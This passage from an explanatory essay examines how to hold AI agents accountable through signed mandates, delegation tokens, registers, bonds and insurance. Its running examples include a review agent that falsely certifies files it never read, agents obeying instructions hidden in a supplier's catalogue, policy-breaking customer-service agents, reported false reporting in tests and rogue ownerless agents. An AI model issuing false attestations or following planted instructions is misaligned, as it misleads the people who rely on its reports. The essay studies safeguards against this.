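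That would catch a thief who swapped the program, but probably not one who hid an instruction in a supplier's catalogue, because the agent would still be running its proper code for its proper owner when it followed the instruction. The resulting order would have valid signatures and might fall within every limit.

### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other companies, applies similar ideas to individual purchases through signed documents called mandates. When the shopper is present, the agent puts together a cart, the seller signs it to guarantee the items and the price, and the shopper signs it on her own device. The signed cart, called a cart mandate, is good evidence that she approved that exact purchase.

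If she wants the agent to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale, she has no cart to sign yet. She can instead sign an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date, and the agent may buy something that meets them. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and her bank that an agent was involved and whether she was present, so they can judge the risk of fraud.

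An intent mandate is weaker evidence than a signed cart. Suppose the purchasing manager signs an intent mandate for "enough brackets for the spring production run", up to 50,000 euros. If the agent buys 500 brackets and she wanted 50, the mandate proves that she authorised a purchase, but the two companies can still argue about what "enough" meant. South expects such ambiguity to be common because people instruct agents through forwarded emails, voice messages and scanned invoices, and the agent has to infer how much authority it has. Specifying a part number and a quantity would avoid most of the argument, but the agent saves the manager less work the more she has to specify.

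She could ask to approve every cart herself, but she might then start signing by habit, like the doctors and arbitrators. South predicts that users will receive thousands of approval requests as agents multiply. NIST compares the effect to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. A mandate signed that way would be strong evidence that the user approved the purchase, even though nobody really decided to make it.

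### Checking authority before each commitment

A signed grant of authority can be genuine but out of date, for example if the purchasing manager signed it in January and left the company in February. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a system that checks an organisation's current record of authority before each transaction. They work for ChainIT, the company behind the system, and their paper presents a design without trial results.

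Under this design, the manufacturer keeps a versioned record of who may act for it, in what role and within what limits. A manager with authority under that record can give an agent a narrower grant for particular suppliers, purposes and amounts. The grant is permanent evidence of what she permitted, but it isn't enough to make a payment. When the agent proposes one, the system does the following:

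1. It checks that the manager's authority and the grant are still in force and cover the transaction.
2. It reserves the amount against the available budget.
3. If the transaction is out of the ordinary, for instance because it involves a new payee or a changed bank account, it asks a person with independent authority to approve the exact details.
4. It issues a credential that works once, for this transaction only.

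The single-use credential contains a hash of the payer, payee, amount and other details. If someone changes the bank account after the approval, the hash no longer matches and the payment system should refuse to pay. The reservation stops simultaneous requests from spending the same money. Suppose 50,000 euros remain in the budget and two copies of the agent each propose to spend 40,000. Without a reservation, both could read the balance before either spent anything, and together they would exceed the budget by 30,000.

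When the risk is low, the system can rely on a recent stored copy of the record, so the check may miss the latest changes. It also can't help if the manufacturer forgets to remove the manager who left.

Timing is a bigger problem for the purchasing agent. The design focuses on payments, but the agent commits the manufacturer when it writes "we accept", perhaps weeks before any money moves. If the system ran its checks only at payment, it might block a payment the manufacturer already owed, and the supplier could sue for breach of contract. Blackburn and colleagues intend the checks to cover other consequential actions too, and sending an acceptance should certainly count as one.

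### Passing authority on and taking it back

The purchasing agent might ask a freight agent run by another company to arrange delivery for up to 3,000 euros. The freight agent might then have a third agent buy insurance. No agent should have more authority than the one that appointed it, and the insurer should be able to trace the request back to the manufacturer. South warns that chains like this can form without any clear mechanism for narrowing the authority at each step.

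*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several such mechanisms. One uses macaroons, tokens that any holder can restrict further but nobody can loosen. The issuer computes a first signature, *s*₀, from a secret key. To add the restriction "freight only, up to 3,000 euros", the purchasing agent's software computes *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, restriction), where *H* is a hash function that nobody can feasibly reverse, and passes on *s*₁ but not *s*₀. The freight agent can add more restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove this one without *s*₀. The issuer checks the token by recomputing the signature from the secret key.

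Limiting each agent's authority doesn't limit their combined spending. If the purchasing agent gives three other agents a limit of 50,000 euros each, none of them has more authority than the purchasing agent, but together they could spend 150,000 euros. They need a shared budget that each agent must draw on before it commits to anything.

Revoking an agent's authority can be slow. Suppose the manufacturer cancels the grant at 9:10, but the agent holds a token issued at 9:00 that lasts an hour. A supplier that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting orders until 10:00. If the supplier instead looks up the grant's status before each order, it can stop almost immediately, but it can't accept orders while the lookup service is down. Tokens that last five minutes would be a reasonable compromise for small orders.

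Cancellation also has to reach agents further along the chain. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can keep working after the agent that appointed it has changed its plan. But some agents work for several principals, so cancelling one grant shouldn't necessarily stop them. If two factories have authorised the same freight agent and one withdraws, the agent should keep working for the other. One system in the survey allows this by keeping a shared agent's access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid.

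Cancelling a grant doesn't cancel contracts already made under it, so the manufacturer still has to pay for an order the supplier accepted at 9:05. Even an order at 9:30 might bind the manufacturer if a court borrows the idea of apparent authority from agency law and the supplier had no way of knowing about the cancellation.

### What each credential proves

People sometimes describe an agent with good credentials as "trusted" or "verified", which suggests that one check has settled everything. A relying party usually has at least four separate things to find out:

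| Question | What could answer it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who is behind the agent? | An identity record from an issuer the relying party trusts | The named company may not have authorised this act |
| Was the agent allowed to do this? | A signed grant that is still in force | The agent may state something false while acting within its authority |
| Is the statement true? | An independent log, a test or an inspection | The statement may be true and the company insolvent |
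| Can the company pay? | A credit check, a bank's approval or money set aside | The company may refuse to pay and force a lawsuit |

For a purchase order, the supplier mostly cares about identity, authority and money. Whether the statement is true matters more for the review agent's certificate, because neither a seal nor a grant is evidence that the agent read the files. A manager who sees a row of green ticks next to the agent's name could easily forget this.

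Even the design in *Provable Authority* doesn't establish that the manufacturer can pay. Reserving 40,000 euros against a purchasing budget keeps the agent within that budget, but the company's bank account may still be empty. Card payments offer more assurance because the shopper's bank approves each one. A supplier that ships first and invoices later gets no such assurance.

### Registering agents

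Credentials are useful only if somebody trustworthy issues them and the other side insists on seeing them. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, thinks this will require a public register. She compares AI agents to companies, which must file a name and an address where people can deliver legal papers. Someone with a claim against a company can then sue it without tracking down its shareholders.

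Hadfield argues that if a legislature makes the user or the developer strictly liable for what an agent does, it will also have to require every agent to have a public link to that person or company. Private registers could help, but their rules apply only to their members and to the parties to a transaction, so they would do little for a bystander injured because of a false safety certificate.

Hadfield would also make businesses check an agent's registration before dealing with it. Revoking the registration could then work as an off-switch, since the agent would lose most of its economic value. The advantage over suing is that nobody has to find the agent or its owner. Revocation would have to be quick, though. *Governing AI Agents* doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will be effective against agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale.

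Cars and companies are fairly easy to count and tend to last for years, but AI agents can be copied or retired at machine speed, which makes it harder to decide what counts as one agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues against central registration for this reason and proposes that agents generate their own identifiers from cryptographic keys. But a self-made identifier shows only that the same key was used twice, so someone still has to connect it to a person.

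Registering the businesses that run agents, and letting each business issue identifiers to its own agents, would probably be more practical. The manufacturer could then run 200 copies of its purchasing agent for an hour without filing 200 forms. US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a register of agent providers at the Federal Trade Commission, according to Enterprise DNA's *Senate AI AGENT Act Would Force Agent Providers to Register*. That article describes the bill as a discussion draft from June 2026, while The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Warner has introduced it. A register of providers would give the supplier someone to ask, but if thousands of customers use the same provider's agents, the supplier would still need the provider to identify the customer who placed the order.

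Registration could also be voluntary. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels: a basic one that assigns an identifier, a standard one that offers legal protections as an incentive to join, and a full one that requires a bond. Anyone planning a fraud would presumably not register, but that matters less if suppliers refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

### Standards work at NIST

The most prominent US government work on agents' credentials is at NIST, and it is still at the planning stage. The February paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to AI agents, and drew more than 600 formal responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.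 In late October, Booth (2026) published a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Galluzzo (2026) still called the project "planned" in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a talk on 10 November.

NIST's project won't initially address the supplier's main problem. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project is not aimed at external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may be. NIST is sensibly starting with a company's own agents, because the company can control both the agent and the systems it uses. But a company already knows which agents are its own. A supplier that receives an order from a stranger needs the help more, and for now it will have to rely on private schemes or a phone call.

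### Shell companies

A credential can accurately identify a principal that isn't worth suing. Suppose the order for 500 units comes from an agent acting for a company formed last week, with one euro of capital and a rented mailbox. The company's identity record is accurate, its director signed the grant, and the order is within the limits. If the company doesn't pay, the supplier may collect nothing even if it wins in court.

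One response is to identify the people who own and run the company. In ChainIT's design, an organisation's identity record may include its owners and officers, and ChainIT's paper notes that checks against US sanctions lists may require analysing indirect owners too. This information is often hard to get. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a federal rule that would have made them report their real owners.

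Knowing the owner also doesn't make the owner liable. Because of limited liability, shareholders usually don't have to pay a company's debts, and courts make exceptions only in unusual cases such as fraud. The supplier can still use the information to decide whether to deal with the company or to ask for payment in advance. Suppliers have long managed the risk of unpaid debts with credit checks and deposits. Agents could increase that risk by forming companies and placing orders much faster than a person could, so it seems unwise to let software extend credit to a new company just because its credentials are valid.

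### Privacy

Shoppers have good reasons not to give every shop a permanent record of their identity. Even if an agent's identifier doesn't include a name, shops could use it to combine their records and work out that the same person bought a pregnancy test, a cot and a book on divorce. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for separate parts of someone's life, such as work and home. Lin and colleagues would let people prove a single fact, such as being over 18 or not under sanctions, without revealing anything else.

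A shop rarely needs a customer's name unless something goes wrong. A bank could therefore verify a shopper's identity, give her agent a different identifier for each shop, and reveal her name only if a court ordered it to. Shoppers would have to trust the bank not to misuse its records, but most already trust it with their card purchase records.

The manufacturer has less need to hide its name, but it may want to hide its limits. A supplier that can see that the agent is allowed to spend 50,000 euros has little reason to offer a price of 40,000. The same kind of proof could show that the order is within the limit without revealing the limit. The agent should produce the proof only for a price it is ready to accept, because otherwise the supplier could discover the limit by making a few test offers.

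### Agents that nobody owns

All these schemes depend on somebody being willing to sign for the agent. Lin and colleagues argue that because AI has no legal status of its own, tying each agent to a person or organisation is the only workable approach for now. But an owner can die or disappear, and someone who wants an untraceable agent can download an open-weight model and run it without credentials.

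Credentials can't trace an ownerless agent to a responsible person, but they can help others avoid it. If every grant of authority expires after 90 days unless a person renews it, an agent whose owner has died will soon be unable to deal with anyone who checks. The agent might still find people who don't check, particularly if it can pay in cryptocurrency. AI Frontiers published proposals in 2026 that combine registration with financial controls to stop rogue agents from acquiring large amounts of money. A supplier might also reasonably accept an ownerless agent that has put up enough collateral, because the supplier could claim against the collateral without knowing who was responsible.

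### Several responsible parties

More than one party can also be responsible for what an agent does. Suppose the order for 5,000 units went out because the manager uploaded an old production plan, the model misread a column in it, and the software firm that set up the agent had turned off a check on quantities. The manager and the firm can each plausibly blame the other or the model. If each thought the other was approving large orders, a credential with only one name on it won't show whose job that was.

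In ChainIT's design, each agent's registration identifies the organisation, the responsible person or role, the software and its version history. This makes it harder for a software firm to claim that a manufacturer was using a different version. Someone could still keep a valid identity and quietly switch to a different model, so Ramil and colleagues want to compare an agent's behaviour with what its registered model would normally do.

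Even a perfect record of who did what wouldn't determine who should pay. A contract can settle this for the supplier by making one party liable for the whole order. The supplier can then claim against the manufacturer, whose name is on the grant, and the manufacturer can try to recover its loss from the software firm or the model's developer. This is fair to the supplier, which chose neither the software firm nor the developer. The manufacturer may not recover its full loss, because software contracts often cap the software firm's liability at the fees the customer has paid.

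People injured because of a false safety certificate have no contract that names the responsible party. They may have to claim against the deployer, the developer and whoever relied on the certificate, and each could argue that someone else was at fault. Hadfield leaves it to legislatures to decide whether the user or the developer should be liable. Until they do, a register entry would at least give injured people a name and address to start from.

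## Bonds, insurance and staked collateral

A supplier that traces an order to a shell company with one euro of capital knows whom to sue but will collect almost nothing. It would be better off if somebody had set money aside before it accepted the order. Customers could also ask for money to be set aside before they rely on the review agent's certificate. If they are sure of being compensated when a certificate proves false, they may not care whether a person signed it.

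Of the four parts of accountability, compensation is the one that pledged money provides best. Pledged money also works as a sanction if the party at fault is the one who loses it. But a party can pay without explaining or correcting anything, so pledged money can't fully replace an accountable signatory.

### Who pays first, and who bears the loss

Bonds, insurance and stakes differ in who ultimately bears the loss. When a contractor builds a school, the school district may require a surety bond. If the contractor abandons the job, a surety company pays the district up to the amount of the bond and then claims the money back from the contractor. A liability insurer also pays the injured party, but it normally can't recover the money from its policyholder, who pays only premiums and a deductible (the first part of each loss). With a stake, someone locks up money in advance and forfeits it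 if the obligation isn't met.

| | Surety bond | Liability insurance | Forfeited stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | The surety | The insurer | Whoever holds the locked money |
| Who bears the final loss | The agent's owner, or the surety if the owner can't repay | Mostly the insurer, which spreads it over all its premiums | Whoever put up the money |
| Who has a reason to take care | The owner, and the surety when it chooses whom to back | The insurer, and the owner as far as its deductible and future premiums go | Whoever put up the money |

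A customer who suspects that a company might knowingly issue false certificates is safer with a surety bond or a stake than with insurance. Insurers often refuse claims that arise from a policyholder's fraud or recklessness, whereas a surety usually has to pay the victim first and then seek repayment from the company.

Other trades routinely use these devices. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists performance bonds in construction, liability insurance for doctors and lawyers, and escrow on online marketplaces, where a third party holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive.

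### How large a bond has to be

Suppose the company that runs the review agent can save 5,000 dollars by letting it certify files that it hasn't read. If *p* is the chance that someone proves the certificate false, and the company then forfeits a bond of *B*, the false certificate costs it *pB* on average. It doesn't pay if this exceeds the gain, *G*:

*p* × *B* > *G*

With a gain of 5,000 dollars and a 40% chance of detection, the bond must exceed 12,500 dollars. This assumes the company keeps its gain even when caught. If it also had to return the gain, a bond above 7,500 dollars would be enough.

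A bond of 12,500 dollars would cover only an eighth of the loss for someone who lost 100,000 dollars by relying on the certificate. The bond needed for deterrence depends on the gain from a false certificate and the chance of detection, while the bond needed for compensation depends on the victim's loss, so there is no reason to expect one amount to suit both purposes. A victim who never finds out that the certificate was false collects nothing, however large the bond is.

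A single bond may also stand behind many certificates. If the agent issues 100 false ones before anyone challenges the first, the company gains 500,000 dollars and forfeits 12,500. The bond has to grow with the number of certificates that people could still challenge, which an agent can increase overnight.

Many false certificates are probably mistakes, but a bond can still give the owner a reason to prevent them. If the owner has posted a $12,500 bond and 40% of false certificates are detected, each false certificate costs the owner $5,000 on average. An independent check that cut the share of false certificates from 5% to 1% would then save $200 per certificate, so the owner should be willing to pay up to that much for it.

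*Tempting the Agent* (2026), a mathematical model of markets for AI agents, notes that very large bonds could be self-defeating, because money locked in a bond can't earn anything elsewhere. If an operator loses $6,000 a year in interest on a $100,000 bond and earns $5,000 a year in fees from honest work, it has little reason to stay honest or to stay in business. The model's assumptions rule this case out, so the model doesn't show how likely the case is.

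### The owner's money and the agent's behaviour

If the review agent issues a false certificate and its owner forfeits 12,500 dollars, the agent will keep working as before unless somebody changes it. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that nobody can shame an agent into compliance, or meaningfully fine or imprison it. Agents today also own no assets. Unless the law one day lets them, the money comes from the owner, so the owner is the one with a reason to be careful.

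A bond that puts the owner's money at stake may be enough, because the owner can test the agent, limit what it certifies or pay a person to check its work. But the bond can only be as effective as the owner's control over the agent. If the agent skips files and the owner can't find out why, the owner can check everything it does or stop using it, and either might cost more than the agent saves.

The owner could also warn the agent in its instructions that a false certificate will cost 12,500 dollars. This might well make the agent more careful, since instructions affect how models behave, but the warning would work equally well if there were no bond.

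Some designers want agents to have something of their own to lose. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests "compute bonds", in which an agent deposits processing time and forfeits it for violating a contract. Xu proposes that agents pledge their reputation, a public score that is based on past work and falls when they default. Neither would deter an agent that isn't disposed to protect its processing time or its score. The owner can buy more processing time. The owner can also escape a ruined reputation by launching the same agent under a new name, unless customers insist on a long record or a credential that names the owner.

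### Insurers that stand behind an agent

Between December 2025 and October 2026, researchers published four designs for attaching money to what agents do. Two of them rely on an insurer or underwriter.

Hu and Chen (2025), in *Insured Agents*, propose that agents buy cover from specialist insurers, which could themselves be AI agents, instead of each posting a full bond. For the review agent, the design would work like this:

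1. An insurer inspects the agent, sets a premium and locks up a stake. The agent's side may add a smaller deposit as a deductible.
2. The agent shows customers proof of its cover before they rely on it.
3. A customer who suffers a loss files a claim with evidence and a small bond. The insurer, which has access to the agent's private logs, pays or refuses.
4. If the insurer refuses, the customer can post a further bond, which the insurer must match. An outside verifier then decides, and the loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee.

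Hu and Chen prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it, under three conditions. The insurer's stake must at least equal the customer's loss. The deductible plus the value of the agent's future business must exceed the gain from cheating. Finally, twice the loss plus the bond the customer posts to bring in a verifier must exceed the verifier's fee, or a customer with a good claim won't pursue it. For example, a customer who lost 50 dollars and had to post a 100-dollar bond would give up if the verifier charged 300.

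This design has the advantage of separating compensation from deterrence. In the running example, the insurer stakes 100,000 dollars to cover the loss, and the agent's side needs to put only a little more than 5,000 dollars at risk. But Hu and Chen assume that customers notice every loss and that the verifier never makes a mistake. If only 40% of false certificates were discovered, the agent's side would again need to put more than 12,500 dollars at risk. Future business is also worth nothing to an owner who plans to disappear. The paper offers a mathematical model and a research agenda, but the design has not been tested in practice.

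The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua, Peng and colleagues set out in *Quantifying Trust*, has different rules for different jobs. If an agent is only making a slide deck, the customer's fee stays in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work. If the agent needs the customer's money to do the job, an underwriter can cover that money too. In the paper's example, a customer wants an agent to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars and agrees to a fee of 2 dollars:

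1. The customer puts the fee in escrow.
2. An underwriter assesses the job and asks the customer for a premium of 20 cents and the business that runs the agent for collateral of 1 dollar.
3. Once both have paid, the system releases the 10 dollars and the agent makes the exchange.
4. The agent submits the bank's receipt, and an evaluator compares it with the signed agreement.
5. If the exchange failed, the customer gets the fee back and can claim the lost money from the underwriter, up to a limit. The business may forfeit its collateral.

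A customer who declines the cover can go ahead at their own risk.

The underwriter in the paper's simulation calculates the premium by multiplying its estimate of the chance of failure by the amount the collateral doesn't cover, then adding a margin. For a 1,000-dollar job with a 10% chance of failure and 400 dollars of collateral, the premium would be 60 dollars before the margin, or 72 dollars with a 20% margin.

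Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 transactions with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter judged risks perfectly and added no margin, customers bought cover in 44.6% of transactions and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost $1,412. A premium without a margin breaks even on average, so this loss was probably bad luck, which a margin is meant to absorb. When the underwriter doubled its premiums, customers bought cover in only 12.6% of transactions and their losses fell by 24%.

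The underwriter did worst when it recognised none of the risky jobs. It priced cover so low that customers bought it in 82% of transactions, and it lost $67,483. Customers' losses fell the most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter was underestimating risk and heading for insolvency. The simulation assumed that the underwriter could always pay claims, but a real one in that position couldn't. The simulation also used invented failure rates and customer choices, so its results illustrate the trade-offs but don't predict what a real market would do.

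### Paying claims from a deposit

The other two designs pay victims directly from money that the agent's operator has deposited. Both hold the deposit in a smart contract, a blockchain program that releases money according to fixed rules, so the operator can't simply refuse to pay.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, are mainly concerned with damage to databases and other computer systems. Suppose an agent has permission to delete old records and deletes too many:

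1. Before the agent starts, its operator deposits a bond and registers what the bond covers, how to undo the damage, what counts as evidence and how to calculate the payout.
2. When the agent deletes the records, the software connecting it to the database signs a receipt showing what changed.
3. A recovery program restores what it can from a backup, and a second receipt records what is still missing.
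4. The victim claims for the remaining loss. If nobody challenges the claim within a set period, the contract pays. Arbitrators decide disputed claims and those with weak evidence.

In simulated database failures, this system cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and recovery alone. In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. The bond paid for 1,198 units of the reduction, and the other 1,332 came from harmful actions that didn't take place because the system's rules let the agent do less. An ordinary escrow account run by a single company gave identical results, so the blockchain is useful only if the parties can't agree on a company to trust.

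The design also needs someone to watch for exaggerated claims. In simulations with inflated claims, losses were about five times as high when nobody was there to challenge them. A watcher who must risk a bond as large as the claimant's will challenge only claims that are probably false, and may not inspect small claims at all.

Verifiable agent insurance, from Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, backs specific promises about an agent's conduct. A provider might promise that its email assistant will write only to people on an approved list:

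1. The provider registers the promise as a rule that a program can check, sets a payout for each violation and deposits a reserve.
2. As the agent works, software records each tool it uses. After every entry, it signs a fingerprint of the record and sends it to the user, so that nobody can alter earlier entries unnoticed.
3. A user who suspects a violation files a challenge and posts a bond.
4. The provider has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier. If the record is missing or doesn't match the fingerprints, the user wins automatically.
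5. Otherwise the verifier runs the rule on the record, and the contract pays the user or gives the user's bond to the provider.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues tested the rules on three collections of agent tasks. The rules caught a violation in 451 of the 709 runs that contained one, or 63.6%, and raised false alarms in 6.7% of the runs without one. They caught more than 90% of successful attacks in which outsiders planted instructions for the agent, but fewer than 20% of the runs in which customer-service agents broke company policy. Those agents had often recorded a customer's consent only in conversation, where a simple rule can't detect it.

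Better records can reduce the bond needed to deter violations. For one of the customer-service models, the rules initially caught 16.3% of the runs with violations. At that rate, deterring a gain of $5,000 would take a bond of about $31,000, even if a user filed a claim every time. When the agent recorded consent in a standard form, detection rose to 62.6%, and a bond of about $8,000 would have been enough.

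A provider could empty the reserve it deposited. If it knows how to make its agent break a promise, it can do so in its own sessions and claim the payouts before any real customer files a claim. Users can check the balance before they start, but they can't be sure the money will still be there when they need it. Damage to its reputation would not deter a provider that plans to go out of business.

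### Who decides that an attestation was false

Somebody or something has to declare a certificate false before any money moves, and each design gives that job to someone different.

| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured Agents | The insurer, then an outside verifier | The agent's private logs and the customer's evidence | They proved a theorem but ran no test |
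| Agentic Risk Standard | An evaluator | The finished work or a receipt | They simulated 5,000 transactions |
| Bonded Recourse | Nobody if the claim goes unchallenged, otherwise arbitrators | Signed receipts for the damage and the recovery | They simulated failures and used test systems on one computer |
| Verifiable agent insurance | An independent verifier that applies a fixed rule | A record of the tools the agent used | They checked recorded runs from three collections of tasks |

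The verifier's decision is itself an attestation that other people rely on. To that extent, these designs move the authority to certify from the agent to the verifier. The verifier could post a bond too, but then someone would have to judge the verifier. This chain of judgments has to end with a test anyone can repeat, or with a court or arbitrator whose decision the parties accept.

Verifiable agent insurance would suit cases where an agent certifies only that it opened every file on a list. If the agent certifies that the product is safe, a qualified person may have to repeat the review to settle a dispute.

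Pledged money may then still save a lot of work. If the agent issues 1,000 certificates and customers dispute ten, an engineer has to examine ten products instead of 1,000. But the engineer examines them after the certificates have gone out, and possibly after someone has been hurt. Customers will also dispute only the certificates they have reason to doubt, so most careless reviews will never reach the engineer.

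### What insurers sell and exclude

Many owners will want an ordinary insurance policy instead of an experimental contract on a blockchain. Most businesses have general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Many US insurers base these policies on standard wording from ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 they have been able to add ISO's exclusions for generative AI, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's own description of the three forms:

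- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers products and finished work.

The first form defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses" (quoted in Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*). That definition seems broad enough to include both the review agent and the purchasing agent.

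These exclusions matter much more for the review agent. General liability policies don't usually cover purely financial losses, so they probably wouldn't have covered the manufacturer that ordered 5,000 units instead of 500, even without the exclusions. But if a false safety certificate led to an injury, CG 40 47 could remove the cover that would otherwise have paid the victim.

The exclusions are optional, and nobody seems to know how many policies contain them. Insurers in all 50 states have won approval to exclude AI from standard liability policies, according to *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026). A lawyer Jergler interviewed has seen a growing number of insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms, and expects insurers to start using them soon. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing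 Trends for 2026* reports that some insurers exclude AI from general liability cover altogether, and others only from cover for personal and advertising injury.

Insurers that cover cyberattacks, by contrast, are more often clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE, a large insurer, said its cyber policies still cover a conventional cyber incident if AI caused it. Cases with no attacker are harder. If an agent uses access its owner deliberately gave it to make an expensive decision, such as the purchasing agent's order for 5,000 units, some insurers may say that no cyber incident took place.

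Owners can also buy cover written specifically for AI. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL cover risks such as a model that underperforms or outputs false information, according to Claims Journal, and Doctronic advertises malpractice cover for its prescription software. Several start-ups combine insurance with inspection:

- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) bases its approach on AIUC-1, a set of auditable safeguards for agents that Fortune (2025) describes.
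- Klaimee, in its launch post on Y Combinator's website, says that it asks 30 questions about how a company governs an agent, tries more than 100 ways of making the agent fail, and sets a price within 24 hours.
- Harbor has raised 10 million dollars to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and put its own money behind the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

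This market is still small. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies not designed for them, according to an AIUC report summarised in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC sells policies designed for agents, so it benefits if people believe this, though experts from other insurers and from universities co-wrote the report. If an owner has an older policy that doesn't mention AI, it may cover the agent at no extra charge, or the insurer may dispute the claim. That uncertainty is little help to a customer who wants to know in advance that someone will pay.

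Insurers also struggle to set prices. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li attributes this to sparse records of what agents did and behaviour that varies between runs. The high rates of false reporting in recent tests are also unlikely to have reassured insurers.

### Whether insurance makes owners more careful

People with insurance have less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that insurers often reduce harm anyway, because they lose money when their customers have accidents. Insurers inspect businesses, charge careless customers more and require safety standards. Property insurers, for example, paid to develop safety standards for electrical equipment. Trout works for AIUC but finished the underlying research before joining.

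Trout's argument is most convincing where the insurer can learn more about the agent than the customer can. A customer who receives a certificate can't inspect the review agent, but an insurer with 100,000 dollars at stake can demand the agent's logs, test it on files with planted defects, and perhaps notice within a week that it skims. An insurer that sets premiums by company size alone wouldn't provide this check, although Trout points out that even crude premiums rise with the amount of risky activity and so discourage some of it.

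Insurance can also make accountability worse. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the companies that had been attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An insurer might respond to a false certificate the same way, advising the owner to admit nothing and put nothing in writing. The injured customer might still receive a settlement, but nobody would learn why the agent skipped the files. Trout thinks the only real remedy is for governments to require disclosure and assign liability more clearly.

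### When one model fails everywhere

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 review agents, each with an independent 1% chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss. It should expect about ten claims a year, costing $1 million in total, and will almost never face more than 25, so $2.5 million would almost always cover them.

Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that an update makes them all miss the same defect. Claims still average 1 million dollars a year, but they come all at once and total 100 million. The insurer could pay each victim only 2.5 cents on the dollar. In most years it would look extremely profitable, and its customers would have no warning.

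This is a realistic worry because a few companies supply the models behind most agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues saw the same problem on a small scale. With a bond ten times the largest possible payout, their system paid every claim when failures came in bursts of eight, but ran short when they came in bursts of sixteen. If the verifier that judges claims uses the same model as the agent, it may also overlook the defect that the agent missed.

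Insurers can limit how many agents they cover on any one model, but this helps little if most customers want the same model. They can also exclude such events, and executives cited by Claims Journal say parts of the industry are discussing this. An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves customers without cover in the worst case. Similarly, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers 32.5 billion dollars, many stopped covering terrorism. Construction projects stalled because lenders required the cover, and the US government had to step in.

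GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which summarises the AIUC report, suggests sharing the largest risks through catastrophe bonds, government support or a mutual insurer owned by the model developers. (Investors in a catastrophe bond lose their money if a specified disaster happens.) Trout also favours a mutual. He concedes that pooling does little for rare, enormous losses, and thinks the main benefit would be giving developers a reason to inspect one another. The report argues that cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates. For now, a customer who relies on hundreds of insured agents should find out how many of them use the same model.

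### Owners who can't pay, and owners who can

A bond is most useful when the owner is too poor to be worth suing, since the money is already set aside. But a rule that every agent needs a 100,000-dollar bond would also exclude honest small businesses that don't have that much. A surety or insurer willing to take on such a business can let it pay an annual fee instead. It will probably refuse a company formed last week with a rented mailbox, and that refusal is useful for the supplier to know about.

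Owners often can't pass the cost on to the companies that supply their agents. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial terms from 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. An owner who pays 20,000 dollars a year for a model and owes a customer 100,000 might have to find 80,000 elsewhere. A regulator could require owners to buy insurance before their agents certify anything, as many countries do with drivers.

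Money cannot repair some harms. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude leaked data, irreversible transfers and damaged reputations from their design. Hua, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that defamation, loss of privacy and psychological harm lack an agreed monetary measure. Courts award money for deaths and injuries, but people would rather have a machine that worked. A bond on a safety certificate is therefore useful mainly for deterring false statements, and this depends on detecting them. If a defect takes ten years to appear, the owner may have withdrawn the bond long before.

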